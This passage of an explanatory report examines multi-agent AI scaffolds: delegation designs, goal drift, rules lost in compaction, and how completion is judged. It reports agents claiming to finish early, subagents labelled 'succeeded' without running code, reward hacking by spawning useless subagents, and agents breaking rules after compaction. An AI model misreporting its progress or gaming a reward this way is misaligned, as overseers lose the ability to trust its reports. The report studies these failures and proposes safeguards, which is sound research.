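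Cursor's next design removed the planner and let the executor plan as it went, so that it could assign new work without waiting for every agent. Cursor also dropped the judge, having found the agents reasonably good at following instructions to completion. The executor then slept at random, stopped starting agents, did the work itself and claimed to be finished too early. Lin thinks it had too many jobs at once, including planning, research, supervising workers, reviewing code, merging changes and judging completion. Anthropic's team leads share two of these faults, doing the work themselves and stopping early, so the problem may not be specific to Cursor's scaffold.

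The final system divides the executor's job among many agents. A root planner is responsible for the user's whole request but writes no code. When part of the job is big enough, it creates a subplanner that is fully responsible for that part, and subplanners can do the same. Workers take individual tasks, edit their own copies of the project and have no information about the larger system. When a worker finishes, it writes a handoff describing what it did and any concerns, surprises or departures from the task. The scaffold sends the handoff to the planner that requested the work. Even a planner that considers itself done receives handoffs and can respond with new tasks. Planners don't have to wait for a whole batch of workers to finish, so a slow worker delays only the work that depends on it.

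Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes. A single integrator soon became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers, so Cursor removed it. The system instead allows occasional conflicts and a small, steady rate of errors, and Lin suggests a final clean-up pass before any release. The system eventually ran for a week without human intervention.

Lin's history is good evidence of how each design failed, since the team logged every message and command. It's weaker evidence that the final design is the best one, because Cursor built one main project with it and revised the instructions along the way, and Lin reports no controlled comparison between the designs.

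### How models learn to delegate

Cursor's planners had to learn their roles from prompts, and Lin says their models had no explicit training for this way of working. Some developers now train models to direct subagents. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) presents a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that can break a task into sub-problems and work on them concurrently, an arrangement called Agent Swarm. Moonshot AI trained the model with a method called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. According to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model practiced creating subagents, assigning them tasks and using their output in its response. It was rewarded both for creating subagents and for solving the problem correctly.

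A model that starts out bad at delegation will often do better alone, so a reward for correct answers could teach it never to delegate. This is a plausible reason to add a second reward for creating subagents, which keeps the model practicing. On its own, the second reward would encourage reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. For example, the model could start a dozen agents with nothing useful to do. The reward for correct answers only partly counteracts this, because a model can solve a problem correctly and still start agents it didn't need.

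OpenAI says it trains GPT-6 Astra to divide work among subagents. In August 2026, it wrote that the previous generation, GPT-5.6, had a "strong sense" of how many subagents to create and when. OpenAI still recommended telling GPT-5.6 when to use subagents, so that it would use extra tokens only where they were likely to improve the result. In May, Codex had created subagents only when the user explicitly asked.

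Ordinary software can also make the decision. In Anthropic's dynamic workflows, a script holds the plan that Claude would otherwise work out turn by turn. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold for small language models that scores each task from 0 to 10 before work begins and splits it only if the score reaches a threshold. The score combines the length of the request, the number of separate requirements, the range of subjects, the tools it seems to need and the depth of reasoning suggested by words such as "list" or "design". This means a small model doesn't have to make a difficult judgement, but the score is based on the wording of the request, which can be a poor guide to the work involved. "Migrate this module to the new interface; do not stop until every test passes" is only fourteen words long, so it would get the lowest score for length whether the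 module had forty places to change or four thousand.

### What happens to the goal

An orchestrator can give a subagent the wording of a goal without the mechanism that enforces it. By default, that mechanism usually stays with the top-level agent. Claude Code allows one goal per session, and its evaluator judges the main conversation. UK AISI's scaffold has a setting that sends an agent back to work when it stops using tools, but the setting applies only to the top-level agent. An ordinary subagent in either system works until it decides it has finished or reaches a limit.

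The orchestrator usually rewrites part of the user's goal as a task, so the subagent sees "convert these five places and run their tests" without the user's original instruction. A fork does receive the original instruction, because it copies the conversation. Most of Claude Code's subagents also read the project's instruction files, so they will see "never stop until all tests pass" if the user has written it there. In non-interactive runs, users can also add a sentence to the system prompt of every subagent except forks. None of these methods gives the subagent its own evaluator.

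Giving every subagent the whole completion condition can do harm. If eight subagents are all told not to stop until every test passes, the first to finish will see failures caused by the other seven's unfinished work, and may start editing the places assigned to them. Cursor had a similar problem when it required the code to be completely correct before every save to the shared version history. A single small error could halt the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to fix it, and many got in each other's way. Giving each subagent a condition it can meet alone, such as passing the tests for its own five places, avoids this problem. The orchestrator can then run all 200 tests at the end.

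Cursor's final design gives each subplanner and worker full responsibility for its own part, while the root planner keeps the original instructions. Claude Code goes further by letting users enforce persistence for each member of a team, with a hook that runs whenever a member is about to go idle and sends it back to work with feedback.

Without such a hook, a subagent may stop after converting only four of its five places. The orchestrator's goal is still active, so the evaluator should give the orchestrator another turn. The orchestrator can then resume the same subagent, which still has its history, or explain the fifth place to a new subagent.

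## What persistence and extra agents achieve, and at what cost

The best-documented large runs are the AI companies' own. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described four in enough detail to compare. Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run, and twice produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been a famous open question about how fluids move.

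| | C compiler | Fermat, first proof | Fermat, rerun | Navier–Stokes |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Agents | 16 | Dozens | 1,000 | About 10,000 in the group that succeeded |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 88 hours |
| Output tokens | 140 million | About 6 billion | About 2 billion | About 130 billion |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | About $300,000 (estimate) | About $80,000 (estimate) | "Millions of dollars" |
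| What people did during the run | Improved the tests | Set occasional priorities | Nothing; the scaffold sent reminders | Moved agents between problems and passed on results |

The two estimates multiply output tokens by the public prices of comparable models. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives $40 for its successor. The estimates leave out input tokens, which can be a large part of the bill. The compiler's agents read about fourteen tokens for every one they wrote.

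### The C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes asking 16 agents to write a C compiler from scratch that could build Linux. Carlini put each agent in an endless loop much like Ralph. With no orchestrator, each agent picked its own tasks, claimed each one by writing a small file, and merged its finished work into the shared project.

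The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $10 each. Their compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and likened it to "a competent textbook implementation", in a passage that Willison quotes. The compiler can't yet replace an established one. Its programs run less efficiently than those from GCC, the standard free compiler, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off. The agents also couldn't make the code for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors small enough, so their compiler calls GCC for that stage.

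By the end, running for longer had stopped helping much. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking code that had worked. The model also mattered, because Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of the one used in this run, could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because agents working without supervision will solve whatever problem the tests define. He had to keep the test output short so that thousands of useless lines didn't fill the agents' context windows. He also had to add a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours running tests instead of making progress.

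### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's agents translated a simplified version of that proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The work was enormous because human proofs skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of published results, most of which nobody had written in Lean.

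The first run, in August 2026, produced 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a multi-year community effort to do the same job, called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" in a statement to Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard also says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The result matters because it shows how quickly agents can now check a long proof that mathematicians already accept.

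Some early attempts failed. The agents made progress at first, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Tianyi Peng, who ran the experiment, moved them to Prove2Me, a platform Peng and others had built at Columbia University. Peng's laboratory there describes the platform as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026). An agent can split a statement into smaller ones, and any other agent can ask which unproved pieces are ready to work on. Peng's only mathematical guidance was an occasional instruction about which theorem to prioritize.

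The rerun used 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a lead agent that divided the work among 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. The scaffold sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. The team finished in about a ninth of the original run's time, used a third of the output tokens, and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

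This can't all be credited to the extra agents, because much else had changed. The model was newer, and Anthropic gave the team 47 lemmas (intermediate results) that the first run had already proved, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem. The first team had to work out much of that plan as it went.

More agents also needed more hardware. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Each agent in the team of 1,000 had its own virtual machine. Smaller proofs need much less. In another experiment, agents on three personal Claude subscriptions used Prove2Me to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a well-known result in number theory, in three days.

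### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows how much people steered the effort. The researchers divided the agents into groups and let them communicate only within their own group. They asked some groups to prove that a breakdown was impossible and others to construct one. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the result. They replaced the model with a better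 version partway through. They also used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas, which they passed to other groups, including the one that found the proof.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the executives put the cost at "millions of dollars". The agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they attempted, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. However, OpenAI used a more capable internal model, whose running costs aren't public.

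A month later OpenAI obtained hundreds of results much more cheaply. It released 372 papers that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them, and almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That excludes the cost of failures, and the model attempted about 4,000 problems. If a failure costs as much as a success, the full cost is about eleven times as high, or $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

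Even so, each result cost a tiny fraction of what the Navier–Stokes work did. The results show that a great deal of new mathematics no longer needs a coordinated team, but not that one agent could have solved Navier–Stokes, since the other problems were different and many were probably easier.

### More computation, parallel search and clean contexts

None of the four large runs included a comparison with a single agent using the same number of tokens. Without one, it's hard to say why a team succeeded, because a team can gain in several ways at once.

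The simplest explanation for any gain is more computation. Ten agents that each use as many tokens as a single agent use ten times as many in total, and a single agent given that many tokens might do as well. Persistence also adds computation, since an agent that would have stopped after one turn may continue for twenty. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure for Anthropic's 2025 research system, in which a lead agent split a question into parts for subagents to investigate. The system used about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat. Anthropic argued that much of the apparent advantage of such systems comes from the extra computation, according to *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026). Early versions of Anthropic's system also wasted tokens by starting 50 subagents for simple queries,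 as Anthropic admits in a passage that Willison quotes.

A team can also search in parallel, as OpenAI's groups did when they pursued opposite answers to Navier–Stokes. If each of *k* independent attempts has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 10% chance per attempt, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. A single agent making the ten attempts in sequence would have the same chance and use about as many tokens, so working in parallel mainly saves time. The gain shrinks if all the agents try the same idea, and it disappears if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded, though Lean can check this for proofs.

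Finally, each subagent has a clean context, which also keeps the orchestrator's context window from filling up. This helps only if a single agent's context would otherwise become too full or cluttered to use well. If the material fits easily in one window, splitting it just adds a step where information can be lost.

### One agent against many at equal budgets

Tran and Kiela turn that last point into a theorem. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in context, and *M* the messages that agents in a team pass on. If the team produces *M* from *C*, then by a standard result called the data processing inequality

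*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarizes. It follows that the lowest achievable error rate using *C* is no higher than the lowest using *M*, because an agent with the whole context could always write the same messages to itself and then apply the same rule to them.

The theorem compares ideal reasoners, but real models use long contexts imperfectly. If a model effectively works from a degraded version of *C*, with some facts overlooked or buried in distractions, the inequality no longer determines whether one agent or a team should do better. A team that filters and checks the material may then recover more of it than one agent reading everything. The premise also fails when subagents search the web or open files that the orchestrator has never read, because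 their messages then contain information that was never in its context.

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require several linked facts, using four models from three families. They compared one model answering in a single call with teams of agents that had the same total limit on reasoning tokens. The teams included a planner whose workers took the steps in order, a group that split the question into parts, a group with different roles, a pair of debaters, and a set of independent attempts with a judge. With 500 reasoning tokens, the single model averaged 39.0% correct, against 38.0% for the debaters, 37.6% for the team that took the steps in order and 34.2% for the team that split the question. At every token limit except the smallest, the single model was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

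Individual results vary more than these averages suggest. On one of the two sets of questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% alone with 500 tokens and 66% with either debate or ordered steps. That comparison may not have been equal despite the equal budgets, because the Gemini models tended to show much less reasoning than the budget allowed in a single call, and more when the work was split across several calls. The experiment also differs considerably from the systems that write compilers, since its "agents" were individual model calls with small budgets, no tools and no long job to remember.

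Kim, Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested agents that take actions, comparing 260 configurations on six kinds of task: web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and work in a computer terminal. Each configuration used either a single agent or one of four team designs. In the independent design, agents worked in isolation and the system combined their outputs. The centralized design had an orchestrator, the decentralized design let agents communicate directly, and the hybrid design did both. The researchers kept prompts, tools and total computation the same.

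The results ranged from a gain of 80.8% over the single agent, in financial analysis with an orchestrator, to a loss of 70.0%, in game planning with isolated agents. These changes are relative, so if one agent solved 30% of the tasks, the gain would bring a team to about 54% and the loss would leave it at 9%. Every team design did worse than one agent at planning, by at least 39%. In web browsing, direct communication gave a gain of only 9.2%.

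An orchestrator also limited the spread of mistakes. Errors grew 17.2-fold when isolated agents' outputs went straight into the result, compared with 4.4-fold when an orchestrator could catch some errors first.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent solved more than 45% of the tasks. Models have improved since 2025, so a single agent now passes that mark on many more tasks, and a team has less room to help. But 45% is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains just over a third of the variation in performance. The statistical model was better at predicting which design would work best, and was right for 87% of the configurations that weren't used to fit it.

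Holding computation constant means that each member of a team gets only part of the budget. This is the right way to test whether the team design itself helps, but a company deciding whether to pay for more agents doesn't have to keep the budget fixed. It can give a team fifteen times the tokens if the result is worth the money. A single context window also can't hold a proof of 13 million lines, so a single agent on the Fermat project would have had to keep compacting its conversation or restart from its files.

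### Which jobs split well

In Carlini's compiler project, a team of agents divided its work well at first but later failed to. While the test suite had hundreds of separate failures, each agent could take a different one. After the pass rate reached 99%, each agent took a different small program to compile. The team then moved on to the Linux kernel, which is effectively one giant test. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so sixteen agents did no better than one.

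Carlini changed the test so that the agents could divide the work. A new script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, which was known to work, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve one of the selected files, and the script could narrow it down further. This let different agents find bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler compiled a particular pair of files, and finding these required another method.

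The migration from the earlier sections has both kinds of work. The forty calls are easy to split among agents, which can convert and test most of them separately. The three failing date tests are not easy to split because the same two wrong conversions cause all three failures, so three agents assigned one test each would end up working on the same two lines.

Formal proofs are unusually easy to divide among agents. Once a lemma has an exact statement in Lean, an agent can prove it without knowing how the others are proving theirs, and Lean will reject the proof if it's wrong. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly observes that agents in general work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as independent peers. Game planning is unusually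 hard to divide because each step limits the ones that can follow.

Even a job that splits well can be given too many agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use in teams of agents building applications and found that the average per agent was lowest at around eight agents. Beyond that, both the average and the total rose. Eight isn't necessarily the best size, because splitting the same job among more agents can lower the average by itself. But the rise beyond eight means that each additional agent created enough extra work to raise the average, even with more agents sharing the job.

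### Where the gains were small

Will Larson, a software executive, reported that subagents mattered little in his company's workflows. Results from Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest one possible reason. Coordination overhead did more harm to tasks that needed many tools, such as business workflows with sixteen, because splitting the token budget left each agent with too few tokens to use the tools properly. A workflow that one agent can finish comfortably also gains little from a subagent's clean context.

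Long runs can also fall short because the agent doesn't come up with a good idea. If a company asks an agent to invent a better way of training language models, the agent can spend weeks on experiments without finding one. There is also no equivalent of Lean, the proof checker, to reject a weak result.

If an agent exaggerates its progress on a lemma, the next agent to look at the graph will see that the lemma is still unproved. But an exaggerated report about a training method looks much like an accurate one until somebody examines the experiments.

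## How instructions and results get lost

Suppose that at the start of the migration the user also says, only once, "do not change the public interface". The module's public interface is the set of functions that the company's other programs call, and those functions should work as before whichever supplier functions the module uses underneath. Over a long run, the agent may stop following the instruction, or the scaffold may delete it when compacting the conversation. An orchestrator may also leave it out of a subagent's task message, and the subagent's report may leave out failures and doubts. All of this can happen without an agent deliberately breaking a rule, which is a separate problem.

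### Drift while the instruction is still in context

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in an agent managing a portfolio in a simulated stock market. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In some runs, the agent also received emails and news articles containing arguments for a competing goal, such as profit, but no orders to switch. In other runs, the system prompt instructed it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions.

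The main drift score measures how far the share of the agent's budget put into the right stocks falls below the share in an undisturbed run. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models under pressure scored between 0.25 and 0.37 if the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was profit. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other significantly reduced drift in every case.

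The stronger wording was not enough to prevent drift when the agent had to change direction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones. In general, the models drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying wrong ones.

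To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instruction explains little of it. They then filled the profit phase with meaningless answers attributed to the agent, and drift rose with the number of answers. This suggests the agents were copying their own earlier behavior, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. An agent that has made 39 similar edits in a migration might make the fortieth the same way, even if the user had asked for an exception.

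Newer models do better in the same simulated market. According to *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), they mostly keep to their goals even under pressure, but they often drift when they continue a trajectory that a weaker agent began. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this drift. A scaffold that switches to another model partway through a run could cause the same problem.

Agents also lose track of instructions in long tasks where nobody is arguing for a different goal. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gradually lengthened tasks in four areas, including web browsing and databases, and collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 variants and Claude models. As the tasks grew, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgotten constraints, became the dominant failures. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) cite research on web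 agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was part of a longer history. The agents lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops, even though the relevant information was still in the context window.

### Requirements and prohibitions

An agent can keep following one instruction while it neglects another. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested twelve models in a simulated debugging session. Early on, each model read a file of eight formatting rules, three requiring it to include something and five forbidding something. After 5 to 25 turns, it had to write a long incident report. The conversations fitted easily in the context window, so the rules never left it.

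Mistral Large 3 included the required incident number every time, but it obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the same ban fell from 60% to 10%, while Gemma 4 obeyed it almost every time.

The title claims more than these results support. Gamage recorded compliance with each rule for only four of the models, and those models kept following most of the prohibitions. At turn 25, Mistral Large 3 still avoided the word "however" in every report and the first person in 97% of them. One of the requirements was a marker at the end of each response, and more than half of Qwen's reports lacked it. The rules that models stop following may mainly be those against things they do by habit, such as using bullet points in a long report.

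Gamage thinks the growing conversation draws the model's attention away from the rules. Gamage acknowledges another possible explanation, that the model repeats a required phrase because it sees the phrase in its own earlier answers, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves nothing to copy. The migration has the same imbalance. Every test run reminds the agent that the tests must pass, as does the prompt that starts each new turn in Codex, but nothing reminds it of the public functions it has left alone.

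### Rules that disappear in compaction

Compaction can remove a rule from the conversation. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule early in a session, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. The agents then worked through harmless tasks, the scaffold compacted the conversation, and the user asked for something that would break the rule. A program checked what the agents did, for example by reading the address on the email.

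Chen tested nine rules on seven models. With the full conversation in context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of 189 episodes. The rate was 0% for GLM-5.1 and 59% for both DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5.

Agents usually broke a rule because the summary had left it out. Chen used another model to judge 405 compacted conversations, including some with planted text that made this omission more likely. The agents never broke the rule when the summary included it, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary didn't. Chen also tested the cause more directly with GLM-5.1. The model obeyed the rule in a long conversation without compaction, broke it in 60% of cases when Chen gave it a summary with the rule removed, and obeyed it again when Chen put the rule back.

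The model that wrote the summary affected rule-breaking more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of cases when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's.

The loss mainly affected rules specific to one organization. Violations of these rules rose from 0% to 50%, while violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number, rose by only 6 percentage points. Training already discourages models from violating many general norms, so an agent may still refuse to do so after the rule is lost. "Do not change the public interface" is closer to an organization-specific rule, because changing a function is normally acceptable and only the user's instruction forbids it here.

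Heavier compaction led to more violations. Cutting the summary from 300 words to 15 raised the violation rate from 7% to 28%, and in a separate test the rate reached 78% after four rounds of compaction. Chen used short summaries on purpose, so the exact rates may not apply to products that write longer ones. But violations were also common with components from widely used agent frameworks. In 20 episodes each with DeepSeek-V4, the violation rate was 65% with LangGraph, 95% with LangMem and 100% with a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that drops the oldest messages.

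After compaction in the migration, the summary might list twenty converted places and three failing tests. The scaffold stores the completion condition, "every test passes", separately, so compaction doesn't remove it. The rule about the public interface can be lost because it was in an ordinary message. An evaluator that reads the same compacted conversation may have no record of the rule either.

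OpenAI found a similar weakness while testing a model designed to work for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs until it trained them to do this better, after which the model "remained aligned through longer rollouts". OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't say whether the models had lost the instructions through compaction or had stopped following text that was still in context. Training could help with both problems, since a model can learn to keep the rules when it writes summaries and to follow old instructions.

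### What the orchestrator leaves out

Suppose an orchestrator receives the user's order, including the rule about the public interface. It gives a subagent five places to convert. Its task message lists the files, the old and new functions, and the tests to run, but doesn't mention the public interface.

One of the five places is inside a public function that takes a country as an input. The supplier's new function no longer needs the country, so the subagent removes that input, updates the two tests that supplied it, and reports, "All five places converted, tests pass." The report is true, and the subagent has followed every instruction it received. The orchestrator runs the full suite and gets 200 passes, and the evaluator finds the condition met. The next morning, another team's program calls the function with a country and crashes. The mistake was a missing sentence in the task message,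 so someone reading only the subagent's trajectory would find nothing wrong.

*E2Edev* (2025) describes a similar gap in ChatDev, a system in which agents play roles in a software company. One agent analyzes the requirements, but the agent that writes the code gets only high-level guidance from an "Executive Officer" and never sees the detailed specification. The two methods that omitted requirements most severely were ChatDev and a single model with no requirements analysis. In MetaGPT, a similar system, nearly 30% of the programs written for a set of short problems didn't use the required function names, which would break a public interface. These results come from GPT-4o and other models of its time. Today's models probably omit less of what they are told, but they would still miss requirements that aren't passed to them.

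Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) have built a broader classification of such failures, called MAST, from more than 1,600 records of runs in seven agent frameworks. It has fourteen types of failure in three groups:

| Group | Where the failure arises | Examples |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| System design | The architecture and the agents' roles | Repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
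| Misalignment between agents | Communication during the run | Assuming instead of asking; going off topic |
| Verification | Checks on the output | Stopping too early; accepting a wrong result |

The broken interface involves at least two of these groups. The subagent assumed it could remove the input instead of asking, and the orchestrator accepted the result after checking only the tests.

IBM Research and UC Berkeley's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* later applied the classification to 310 runs in which agents using newer models dealt with faults in computer systems. Runs with Gemini 3 Flash contained 2.6 types of failure on average, and the agent typically failed at a single point. Runs with the open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 5.3, because one small mistake set off others. However, Cemri and colleagues describe verification failures as "near-universal" in these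 runs, so a better model may make fewer kinds of mistake and still wrongly report success.

Counting failures doesn't show how much harm each one does. Cemri and colleagues separate fatal failures, such as not recognizing when to stop, from messy behavior that also occurs in successful runs. A newer paper, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), classifies communication failures only in runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show whether they are just as common in successful runs.

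### What the subagent leaves out

Subagents' reports can be wrong about whether any work took place. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that operated over 23 days and delegated work to specialist subagents 213 times. On 18 March, after its coding subagent had failed repeatedly, the main agent reviewed what had happened. Four of five coding tasks had come back as "succeeded", although the subagent had only described what it was going to do and had never run any code.

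This probably happened because the scaffold takes a subagent's first text reply as its result, so a promise to write some code ends the loop just as a real result would. Springdrift attaches a warning to a result if any of the subagent's tools failed, but a subagent that never uses a tool can't trigger it. The count of four in five comes from the main agent's own analysis of one deployment, and Brady calls the evidence anecdotal.

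Agents can also pass on a conclusion without saying that the evidence for it is weak. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

A doubt is more likely to get lost when it has to pass through more layers of agents. Suppose a subagent in the migration isn't sure whether other programs use the country input. If each agent has an 80% chance of passing the doubt on, independently of the others, the chance that it reaches the user through three reports is 0.8³, or about 51%.

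An orchestrator can't rely on error messages to reveal these losses. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that runs with wrong results often finish without any explicit sign of an error. The cause may be unclear even afterward. Several models given the same final response and the correct answer disagreed about what had gone wrong.

### Keeping rules in place

Chen tested pinning, a remedy for the loss of rules through compaction. The scaffold stores the rules separately and puts them back, word for word, after every compaction. This reduced violations to 0% in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens each time. It also didn't make the agents too cautious. In a test with three models, they completed 99% of permitted actions with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rules were in the ordinary conversation.

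Users can get some of the same protection by choosing where to put a rule. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which many scaffolds preserve. When the rule was a standing instruction from the user, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points. A compaction method that kept the oldest messages also prevented violations. However, pinning works only for a rule the scaffold can extract and quote, so it can't protect an expectation nobody wrote down. A rule pinned in the orchestrator's context also won't reach a subagent unless someone copies it into the subagent's context.

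It's less clear how well restating a rule works when the rule is still in context but the agent has stopped following it. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. Those intervals come from when compliance with the bullet-point rule fell below 50%, so about half of the reports would already break it by then. Gamage also didn't test restating the rules during a run. The stronger wording that Arike and colleagues tested reduced drift, but it was in the prompt from the start.

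Keeping the text of an instruction available isn't always enough to stop an agent from forgetting it. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents follow news and markets over simulated weeks. On most tasks, the scaffold kept the original instruction when it discarded older history, but the paper still lists forgetting the instruction among the behaviors that can make results differ widely between runs.

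Files can carry instructions both across compaction and between agents. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day run at Salesforce in which an agent reproduced a published machine learning result. The main agent's context was reset 47 times, and after each reset the agent reread files containing its plan, its current state and the user's standing decisions. It also used 438 worker sessions, giving each worker a written brief with the goal, the constraints, the files to read and what to return. The researchers report that the agent never lost track of its task. But this was a single project with no comparison run, so it shows only that the method can work.

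One incident in that project suggests that written rules aren't always enough. A worker ended its turn while the job it was supposed to watch was still running, which could leave expensive hardware idle. The researchers' system added a rule against this to every brief, but it happened again. The scaffold then began blocking workers from ending a turn while their jobs were running, and the problem didn't come back.

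The migration could use a similar guard. Before the work starts, the user could add a test that compares the module's public functions and their inputs with a saved list, and prevent the agents from editing the test or the list. The goal "every test passes" would then include the rule about the public interface. A subagent that was never told the rule would still see the test fail if it removed the country input.

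The obvious remedy for false reports of success is to check the work itself. Cemri and colleagues advise developers to require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before an agent can mark a fault as fixed. In the Springdrift case, checking the subagent's record for any attempt to run code would have exposed all four empty results. The main agent did start examining error logs instead of accepting the "succeeded" label, and it gave the coding subagent more precise instructions. It reported that its next attempt worked, but it had made both changes, so it's unclear which one helped.

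A check also depends on what the checker has been told. In the migration, a reviewing subagent that compared the old and new files would detect that the country input was gone. But it might well approve the change as sensible cleanup unless its task message mentioned the public interface.

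## How the system decides that the goal is met

Like that reviewing subagent, the evaluator that ends a persistent run can only apply the condition it receives to the evidence it has. The evaluator may be the working agent, a second model or a script. The scaffold doesn't observe whether the goal is met, so in practice the run continues until the evaluator reports that it is.

### Stopping early, carrying on and passing the check

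An evaluator may accept unfinished work. Suppose the agent in the migration decides that the three date tests aren't relevant and ends a turn with "All relevant tests pass". An evaluator that reads only this message could easily return "met". Nous Research calls this a false positive and advises Hermes users to send a follow-up message or set a more precise goal, but a user who trusts the verdict has no reason to do either.

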